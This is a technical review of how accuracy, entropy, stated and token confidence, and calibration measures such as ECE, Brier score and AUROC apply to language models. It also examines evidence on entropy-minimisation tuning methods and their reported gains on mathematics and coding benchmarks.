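# Accuracy, Confidence and Entropy Minimisation in Tuning Language Models

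## What accuracy, entropy, confidence and calibration measure

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then tune it by training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Tuning can raise the model's accuracy, which is the share of its answers that are right, and its confidence, which is the probability it gives to an answer, right or wrong. The two often rise together, but tuning can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. Some tuning methods, called entropy minimisation, raise confidence directly, without using correct answers. Others reward right or popular answers, which raises confidence as a side effect.

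### From prompt to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become 67%, 24% and 9%. The model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. Before softmax, the scores are divided by a setting called temperature. At low temperatures, the model draws the most likely token almost every time. Greedy decoding always picks that token.

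Four stages of training shape these probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to maximise the log-probability of each next token across a huge corpus; *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the full objective. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers, many of them written by people. Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better. It can be done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model to the judgements, or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, typically in mathematics and code (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

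The meaning of a token's probability changes during training. After pretraining, it estimates how often similar text continues with that token. This differs from how likely the continuation is to be true, because where most writers repeat a misconception, the misconception is the likely next phrase. Reward-based tuning further weakens the link between probability and truth. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that rewards are given to single outputs, never to a distribution. A model therefore gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the highest-rewarded response. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for drifting from the earlier distribution.

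### Entropy of tokens, sequences and meanings

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. For options with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a distribution with all its probability on one option has an entropy of zero.

For example, a model might give 40% probability to a wrong answer on question 1, 35% to the right answer and 25% to another wrong answer. On question 2, it might give 60% to the right answer and 40% to a wrong one. The entropy is 1.56 bits on question 1, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options, and 0.97 bits on question 2. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it gets question 1 wrong and question 2 right, for an accuracy of 50%. If it samples its answers instead, it is right 35% of the time on question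 1 and 60% of the time on question 2, for an average of 47.5%.

Those percentages belong to whole answers, whereas the model itself only produces distributions over tokens. Token entropy applies the formula to the vocabulary at one position in the text. For a whole sequence, the probability is the product of the token probabilities,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(a_1 \mid x) \times P(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_T \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1})$$

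for a prompt *x* and an answer of *T* tokens, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. Products shrink fast. Ten tokens at 90% each give a sequence probability of 35%, which is why researchers often take the geometric mean and report 90% instead. That correction has some empirical success and little theory behind it.

Sequence entropy, the spread over all complete strings, has a worse defect, because it counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Suppose ten samples for the capital of France come back as "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. Their entropy as strings is 1.57 bits, although all ten give the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with semantic entropy, which measures the spread over meanings. The method samples several answers,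 puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other given the question, adds up the probability in each cluster and applies the entropy formula to the clusters. The three wordings of the Paris answer fall into one cluster, so the semantic entropy is zero. The percentages in the two-question example also cover every wording of an answer.

A model can have high entropy over meanings because a question has many correct answers, not because the model lacks knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a prime number may spread its probability over many correct replies. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from the question itself and epistemic if more knowledge would remove it. The entropy formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

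### Three readings of confidence

Confidence applies to a single answer, whereas entropy describes the whole distribution. Researchers measure confidence in three ways. Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when prompted to rate its confidence.

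Agreement directly reflects the answer's probability. If the model answers question 1 a hundred times at temperature 1, its most likely answer, which is wrong, should appear about forty times. Stated confidence need not match this probability. The model samples the tokens of "90%" as it samples any other text, so it can state 90% confidence in an answer it would give four times in ten. *ConfTuner* (2025), a training method for stated confidence, adjusts the distribution from which the model draws this number, between 0 and 100.

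*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's models using SimpleQA, its new set of 4,326 short factual questions that human trainers wrote to be hard for GPT-4. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer, and the two roughly matched for o1-preview, a reasoning model. Stated confidence can be even less informative in smaller models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

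*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that token confidence depends heavily on the text before the answer. Across five open models and four question sets, Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed, changed only the prompt before it, and measured the answer's token probability. This score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence figure. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. A claim that tuning made a model "more confident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which confidence was measured and after which prompt.

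### Calibration and the scores for it

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is just right or wrong. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the simple example of a perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. They also checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

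A model is overconfident when its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy. An overconfident model may still make few confident errors, which are wrong answers given above a chosen level of confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study in which models name the author of a text, counts wrong names given with a stated confidence of 80% or more. These made up 0.3% of all answers for Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's mean stated confidence was 43% and its accuracy was 5%, so its rate of confident errors reflects only a small part of its overconfidence.

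The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* the total. The two-question example exposes the weak spot. Put both answers in one bin, and mean confidence (50%) equals accuracy (50%), so the ECE is zero. Give each its own bin, and the gaps are 40 points apiece, so the ECE is 0.4. Two answers are far too few for the measure, of course. With the hundreds of answers per setting that Kim and Kang used, switching between estimators of ECE moved their comparisons by only 0.005 to 0.027.

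When miscalibration is very large, comparing average confidence with accuracy is enough to reveal it, without careful binning. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The stated chances averaged 0.617, but the model resolved 10.3% of the problems. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between those averages, so the model must have been overconfident in nearly every bin.

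A proper scoring rule avoids bins altogether. It scores each forecast so that the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose an answer is right with probability *q* and the model states *p*. The expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the score is proper: its expected value is lowest when the model states the true probability. In the two-question example each answer scores 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.16. Khaitan and colleagues' model scored 0.351 on the conjectures; stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

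The log score, the other common proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Both answers in the example receive a penalty of 0.51. The two rules differ in how they penalise confident errors. A wrong answer at 90% confidence receives 0.81 under Brier and 2.30 under the log score. At 99% the penalties are 0.98 and 4.61, and at 100% Brier reaches its maximum of 1 while the log score is infinite. A developer choosing between them for training or evaluation is partly deciding how much a rare mistake made with certainty should count.

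A proper score also rewards accuracy, so it is a poor way to rank models on calibration alone. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, and the paper names Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. Yet both had a Brier score of 0.103, which gives little basis for ranking them. The human tester is a clearer example, with a Brier score of 0.105 despite only 70.5% accuracy. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence.

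### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Calibration doesn't show whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. That ability is called discrimination, and its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. In the two-question example, AUROC is 1 because the right answer has 60% confidence and the wrong one has 40%.

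Three invented models, each with 70 right answers out of 100, show how far the measures can diverge.

| Confidence the model gives | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 99% on every right answer, 95% on every wrong one | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The model that always gives 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this degenerate case, which is why a low ECE alone is little evidence that a model's confidence is useful. The model that gives 99% and 95% is badly overconfident but ranks its answers perfectly. The Brier score reflects both faults because it equals a calibration term, minus resolution (how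 far accuracy differs between confidence levels), plus the uncertainty inherent in the overall accuracy, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes.

The overconfident model is also easier to correct than the one that always reports 70%. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so rescaling them leaves it unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains. Someone with a sample of checked answers could map 99% to 100% and 95% to 0%, and the overconfident model's confidence would become a very good guide to which answers are right. No such mapping would help the other model, because a constant 70% holds no information about individual answers.

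Real models show milder versions of this. Kim and Kang's token scores, read after the original prompt, had an average AUROC of 0.757 but were overconfident in every setting. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers, which left a very narrow range for ranking them. In the audit's clean condition, those answers averaged 98.5% stated confidence and 82.9% accuracy.

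Measures of confidence also rank answers differently, and combining them can improve the ranking. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) drew two samples per mathematics question from three open reasoning models. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 73.4 on a scale of 100, agreement reached 70.6, and the average of the two reached 84.2. Averaging would hardly have added ten points if the two measures carried the same information. Semantic entropy also does well by AUROC. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues report 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings.

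### Low entropy without knowledge

A model tends to answer correctly more often when its entropy is low than when it is high, though low entropy does not guarantee a correct answer. Entropy works best for detecting errors that vary from one sample to the next, such as when a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one run and wrongly on another.

Semantic entropy fails to detect errors that a model makes consistently. A model that learned a common misconception in training gives the same false answer every time, so its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help in such cases. The model may be calibrated overall and still give no warning that this answer is wrong.

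A wrong answer given with high certainty does not prove that the model lacks the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge and certainty separately. The researchers identified trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently under a direct prompt, then looked for prompts of equivalent meaning that produced a false answer. Some of the false answers scored above a certainty threshold, and the paper reports rates between 9% and 43% for this combination of error and high certainty. To check that they had correctly separated questions the models had the knowledge to answer from those they did not, the researchers altered the models' internal activations to steer them toward factual answers. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% where the models had shown the knowledge and by less than 8% where they had not. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) adds that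 high-certainty errors of this kind recur across settings, which makes them hard to dismiss as noise.

The other hard case is a confident "I don't know". Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested four small open models on 100 answerable questions and 100 that invited fabrication, such as questions about people who do not exist. Token entropy separated good responses from bad with an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36, meaning that the models tended to state more confidence in bad responses than in good ones. This inversion is probably due largely to the choice of questions, since stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 in Kim and Kang's more ordinary tests. Entropy was also misleading in some cases. Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, because a plausible author and year are easy to produce. A model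 that has learned to decline unanswerable questions also refuses with low entropy, so entropy alone cannot distinguish the refusal from a confident correct answer. Mason and Anand argue, but do not test, that entropy will therefore become worse at detecting dishonesty as models become more honest.

In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) turned facts from the Wikidata database into multiple-choice questions and gave them to 18 open-weight models. Every question had "I don't know" as option A and "No correct option" as option B, followed by up to ten substantive answers. On the 16,637 questions that included the true answer, Qwen2.5-7B was right 6.58% of the time, below the 8.64% expected from random guessing. Its mean confidence was 97.92%, and its ECE was 0.913.

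The model chose "I don't know" on most questions, and the benchmark scored each of those choices as wrong. Confidence here is the raw token probability of the option letter the model picked, so for most questions it measures how sure the model was to select A, the "I don't know" option. Chetvergov and colleagues attribute the extreme gap between confidence and accuracy partly to this habit. The ECE doesn't distinguish high confidence in declining from high confidence in a false claim, so without this context the model would seem to be making confident errors on almost every question. The habit isn't evidence of self-knowledge either, since the model declined questions it could have answered as well as those it could not.

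Mistral's Ministral-3-14B had the opposite profile. It was right 52.38% of the time with a mean token confidence of 54.67% and an ECE of 0.052, making it the best calibrated of the 18 models. But when the researchers removed the true answer from the questions, it picked a false one 95.73% of the time. An ECE applies only to the questions used to compute it and to the test's way of scoring refusals. SimpleQA grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that often says "I don't know" isn't scored as if it had made confident errors.

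## Entropy minimisation and the accuracy it can add

Entropy minimisation does not require correct answers, because entropy depends only on the model's own predictions. It therefore relies on the assumption that a capable model is right more often when it is confident. If this holds, shifting probability toward answers to which the model already gives high probability will, on balance, favour right answers.

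Calculus shows where the probability goes. If an option has probability *p*ⱼ and score *z*ⱼ before softmax, and the logarithms are natural, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j\,(\log p_j + H)$$

A small step that lowers the entropy raises the score of every option whose probability exceeds *e*^(−*H*) and lowers the rest. The step does not depend on which options are right. Repeated steps on a single question eventually put all the probability on the answer that was most likely at the start. In the two-question example, the most likely answer to question 1 is wrong and would go from 40% to 100%, while the most likely answer to question 2 is right and would go from 60% to 100%. Accuracy under sampling would rise from 47.5% to 50%, which the model could have reached without training by always giving its most likely answer.

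To gain more than that, training has to change which answer the model ranks as most likely. It can do this because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that sharpens predictions on some questions also shifts predictions on others, which can make them better or worse.

### Entropy as a signal for classifiers

The idea is older than language models. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, wanted a classifier to learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training learns nothing from the unlabelled examples, so they added an entropy term and maximised

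$$C(\theta,\lambda) = \sum_{\text{labelled}} \log f_{y}(x;\theta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} H\bigl(f(x;\theta)\bigr)$$

Here *f*(*x*; *θ*) is the classifier's distribution over classes for input *x*, *f*ᵧ is the probability it gives to the correct class, and *λ* is the weight of the entropy term. That term pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few examples, which helps if the classes form separate clusters.

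In simulated two-class problems, the entropy term cut the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%. With every label known, the error would have been 10.4%. The unlabelled examples helped most where the classes overlapped least. Grandvalet and Bengio then deliberately broke the assumption by running the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. Cross-validation on the labelled examples set the entropy term's weight, *λ*, close to zero, and the classifier performed about as well as one trained on the labelled examples alone.

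Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) did not use that check in *Tent*, their method for adapting a trained image classifier while it is in use, on pictures unlike those in its training set. For each batch of pictures, Tent recomputes the averages that the network uses to normalise its internal signals, predicts the classes and takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of the predictions. The step changes less than 1% of the parameters. Using a batch matters because the classifier could minimise entropy on a single picture trivially, by putting all the probability on the class it already rates most likely.

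Wang and colleagues first confirmed that predictions with lower entropy had lower error on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, Tent reached an error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for renormalisation alone. It also cut the error of a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers from 18.2% to 10.0% on handwritten digits in one pass. Learning from its own predictions does little to improve a model that is wrong on most of its inputs. When a classifier trained on handwritten digits was applied to house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

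Later methods were more selective about which predictions to sharpen. EATA, for example, updates the classifier only on inputs whose entropy falls below a threshold, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). It skips the rest because adapting on high-entropy inputs can hurt performance, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) explains. The same survey warns that entropy minimisation can let errors accumulate as a model adapts.

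### Three objectives for language models

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used entropy as the only training signal for language models. They argue that pretraining on massive data already makes these models capable, so the models' confidence should be a usable guide before any further tuning.

Their simplest method, EM-FT, resembles supervised fine-tuning without the example answers. The model writes a response to each unlabelled prompt, and training minimises the token entropy summed over the response:

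$$\hat{H}_{\text{tok}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} H\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^i_{<t})\bigr)$$

where *π*_θ is the model's distribution over the next token, *y*_{<t} is the text before position *t*, and *N* is the number of responses. The text stays fixed during the update while the distribution at each position narrows.

EM-RL turns entropy into a reward for reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Agarwal and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on the probability of the whole sequence and one based on token entropy:

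$$r_{\text{seq}}(y) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad r_{\text{tok}}(y) = -\sum_t H\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Suppose the model reaches a point where one token has 60% probability and another has 40%. The sequence reward falls by 0.51 if the response continues with the more likely token and by 0.92 if it continues with the other, so it favours the first. The token reward falls by 0.67 in either case, so it favours responses that pass through few such points. Because both rewards are sums over the response, a shorter response also scores higher when entropy per token is equal.

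EM-INF changes no parameters at all. At each position, it takes the model's scores for the whole vocabulary, *z*, and adjusts them with 5 to 15 gradient steps to reduce

$$\max\bigl(H(\mathrm{softmax}(z)),\ \delta\bigr)$$

The floor *δ*, which worked best between 0.1 and 0.5, stops the reduction before the method becomes greedy decoding. The model then samples a token from the adjusted distribution. EM-INF keeps the top token in place but can reorder the rest, whereas lowering the temperature keeps all tokens in the same order.

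### What the three methods gained and where they failed

For mathematics, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 35,000 prompts. For coding, they trained a different 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 prompts. They compared their methods with SFT and with reinforcement learning in which they rewarded verified answers, using the RLOO and GRPO algorithms. They also compared them with a method that rewarded an answer for agreeing with the other sampled answers, which works only where a program can extract final answers to compare.

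| Training method | Uses correct answers | Mathematics average (%) | Coding average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| SFT | Yes | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Reward for agreement | No | 40.7 | – |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL, sequence reward | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL, token reward | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |

EM-RL with the token reward scored within a point of RLOO on both averages and slightly above GRPO. EM-FT did nearly as well on mathematics, using one response per prompt instead of four and less than a tenth of the computation.

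The gain in mathematics was uneven. With the token reward, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 70.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, but only from 15.6% to 18.9% on the harder AIME 2024 contest. EM-FT lowered the AIME score to 14.4%. It also did not improve results on LiveCodeBench, a coding test with regularly updated problems. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these new problems differ from the pretraining data, which would make the model's confidence a less reliable sign of correctness.

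Changing only the decoding had much smaller effects. EM-INF raised the mathematics average by 1.5 to 2.2 points across three instruction-tuned models. Lowering the temperature until entropy reached a target did better for two of the three. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 4.6% to 10.7% on the full problems, compared with 9.2% for GPT-4o. But each problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the gain amounts to roughly four more solved problems.

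Entropy training did not reproduce the mathematics gains on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's average accuracy on the same five tests was 19.6% before training and between 19.9% and 20.5% after the three kinds of entropy training. RLOO raised it to 25.6% with the same prompts, so the model had room to improve, but training on its own certainty was not enough to achieve this. On the Minerva mathematics test, entropy training lowered accuracy from 22.4% to 19.1% or less. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Llama initially lacks some reasoning habits that Qwen has, which makes its confidence less reliable.

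Their other negative result concerned people's values. The model was given some statements about a person and had to predict whether that person would agree with a new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 65.9% of the time before training and at most 66.3% after it. Training probably made little difference because the model's confidence reflects broad patterns in its pretraining text, which help little in predicting what a particular person thinks.

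### Training on confident answers, or on a single prompt

RENT, a method from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, also uses negative entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning. Its developers report better performance on a wide range of reasoning benchmarks, which they attribute to reinforcing chains of thought that lead to high confidence in the final answer. It plausibly matters where in a solution the entropy occurs. Early on, it may reflect only a choice between sound approaches or wordings. Entropy over the final answer is more informative because a mathematics problem usually has only one right answer.

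Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, found that training on a single prompt could be enough to raise accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to minimise the average token entropy of its responses to one problem, finding the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. After ten training steps, the model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks had risen from 31.3% to 56.0%, and its MATH500 score from 53.0% to 78.8%. Training on many prompts instead of one gave a lower average, 45.4%.

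The entropy loss used no labels, but choosing the prompt required correct answers. Gao and colleagues sampled several responses to each candidate problem, marked them right or wrong and selected the problem with the highest variance in correctness. If a share *a* of the responses is right, the variance is *a*(1 − *a*), which is greatest when half are right. They reasoned that on such a problem the model's distribution is still wide enough for training to change, and the model can already produce a right answer.

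The headline scores are also peak values. Average accuracy peaked around step 10, then declined while the entropy loss kept falling. Across 16 random seeds with identical settings, it differed by as much as a factor of two. As in Agarwal and colleagues' results, the method did little for Llama-3.1-8B, raising its average from 23.6% to 24.3%. It lowered the average of a Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning from 50.6% to 44.7%.

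The model was trained on a single word problem about a sail, which cannot teach it much mathematics. Gao and colleagues conclude that entropy minimisation shapes the model's distribution and adds no knowledge. In support, they found that it stretched the upper tail of the model's scores, making likely tokens even more likely. After training, the model's accuracy fell as the sampling temperature rose.

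The ICML 2026 version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses a serious objection to results on Qwen models. The models' pretraining data may have included the test problems, so training might only help them recall memorised solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to this kind of contamination. For the ICML version, the researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. One unlabelled prompt and about ten gradient steps still produced substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding.

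### Excess entropy in long texts

Another argument for reducing entropy does not depend on confident answers being right. It starts from the observation that language models drift into too much entropy when they write at length. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's entropy on its own text with its log loss, which is its average log score on human text. They call a model entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

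$$-\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\hat{p}}\,[\log \hat{p}(Y)] \;=\; -\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p^*}\,[\log \hat{p}(Y)]$$

where *p̂* is the model's distribution and *p*\* is the distribution of human text. Too much entropy tends to make the model's writing incoherent, and too little makes it repetitive.

Cao and colleagues tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. The models' log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as a human text went on, but their entropy per token rose as they generated their own text, so the gap between the two widened with length. A model learns to predict the next token in human writing, but in use it continues its own output. Once it produces a rare token, the context is unlike most of its training data, so its next predictions spread over more tokens and further odd tokens become more likely.

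More training data would fix this if it made rare tokens rare enough. Cao and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α. After training on *m* tokens, the chance of producing one that appeared only once in training scales as

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For ordinary text, *α* is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and extra data barely helps. For code, *α* is about 1.5 and the exponent is about −1/3. In the real models, miscalibration also shrank slowly or not at all with size on text, and somewhat faster on code. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data.

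This gives a reason to expect some entropy reduction to help even very large models, especially with long chains of reasoning, where a single odd token can derail what follows. But lowering the temperature and instruction tuning, which both reduced entropy, also increased the log loss on human text, meaning that the model gave less probability to things people really write. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle reduce entropy without increasing log loss by favouring tokens whose continuations have low entropy, given a good enough predictor of that future entropy. The procedure they describe takes too much computation to use.

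Their argument also implies that entropy minimisation should stop where entropy equals log loss. The EM-FT and EM-RL objectives have no such stopping point, because their entropy term is lowest when entropy is zero. In practice, early stopping and a weak penalty for drifting from the base model have to limit the reduction in entropy.

In this line of work, only Cao and colleagues measured calibration, and they measured it for entropy over whole texts, not for confidence in answers. Grandvalet and Bengio, Wang and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues report error rates or accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that entropy minimisation could serve as a calibration method that needs few resources, but they leave measuring the effect to future work. Their suggestion is hard to accept without that measurement, because their objective pushes token confidence toward 100% regardless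 of accuracy, and their best model still got 44% of the mathematics questions wrong on average.

### Confidence as a substitute for fact-checking

Researchers had already used preference tuning to improve a model's factual accuracy based on its confidence. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, two early open models. They sampled several biographies of the same person, then used GPT-3.5 to split each biography into claims and turn each claim into a question. For "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello", the question would be which instrument he plays. Llama-1 answered each question 20 times, and the share of the most common answer became the claim's score. In DPO training, they treated the biography with the higher average score as the preferred one.

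This measure of agreement doesn't compare the claim with a source, or even with the model's most common answer. A biography that calls Ma a flautist could get a high score for that claim if the model consistently answers "cello" when asked what he plays.

Even so, the training worked well for biographies. The share of correct facts in Llama-1's biographies rose from 56.8% after ordinary fine-tuning to 78.3%, as measured by an automated comparison with Wikipedia. For Llama-2, it rose from 70.1% to 84.6%. On medical questions, Llama-1 improved only from 63.0% to 64.2%, and its average number of false claims per answer rose from 6.31 to 6.88.

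| Llama-1 biographies | Correct facts per text | Incorrect facts per text | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8% |
| Preferences from the model's confidence | 10.59 | 2.94 | 78.3% |
| Preferences from Wikipedia checks | 14.81 | 3.75 | 81.2% |

The model tuned for confidence made about half as many claims as before and dropped far more false claims than true ones, probably because it had learned to leave out the kinds of details on which its samples disagreed. Entropy minimisation, by contrast, can make a model surer of a doubtful claim without removing it. Tuning on preferences based on Wikipedia removed nearly as many errors and also increased the number of correct facts, which confidence alone did not do for biographies.

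Tian and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that large models are well calibrated. They measured the accuracy of the resulting texts but not whether the tuned models remained calibrated.

### Gains from raising entropy

Training a Qwen model to raise its entropy also improved its accuracy, which is evidence against lower entropy being the cause of the Qwen models' gains. While studying reinforcement learning with a single training example, Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with only an entropy term that rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. Its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points. Tianle Wang, of the CityU Miao Lab, repeated the experiment with the other terms of the objective set to zero, and accuracy rose from 39.8% to 63.8% within 60 steps.

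Tianle Wang tested the model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the training must have changed which tokens were most probable. More varied sampling at test time cannot explain the gain, and the model did worse when it sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

The two directions differ over longer training. Agarwal and colleagues note that training on higher entropy alone eventually collapses, while their own runs converged on large sets of prompts. But a large early gain from either direction suggests that much of the gain comes from something they share. One possible explanation is that almost any small update moves these Qwen models away from a poor default way of answering, such as failing to state the final answer in the format the test expects.

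The scores of the untrained models fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 43.8% on MATH500 according to Agarwal and colleagues, 53.0% according to Gao and colleagues, and about 64% under a standardised evaluation. EM-RL reached 70.8%, which is 27 points above the lowest of these scores and 7 points above the highest. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similar discrepancies in most of the seven reinforcement learning papers they examined, three of which used confidence as a reward. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model when properly evaluated. They argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could produce much of the reported improvement without training.

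However, subtracting 64 from 70.8 may understate the gain from training, because a better evaluation could also raise the trained model's score. A fair comparison would test both models under the same, well-chosen settings.

Experiments with meaningless rewards support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In the *Spurious Rewards* study, which Chandak and colleagues also examined, random rewards raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. Sharpening could still explain this gain. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on two options with equal average rewards, training shifted the model toward whichever option it had favoured at the start. Random rewards might therefore have had much the same effect as entropy minimisation. That explanation doesn't work for training that directly raises entropy, so the result with the 1.5-billion-parameter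 model is stronger evidence against sharpening as the main cause.

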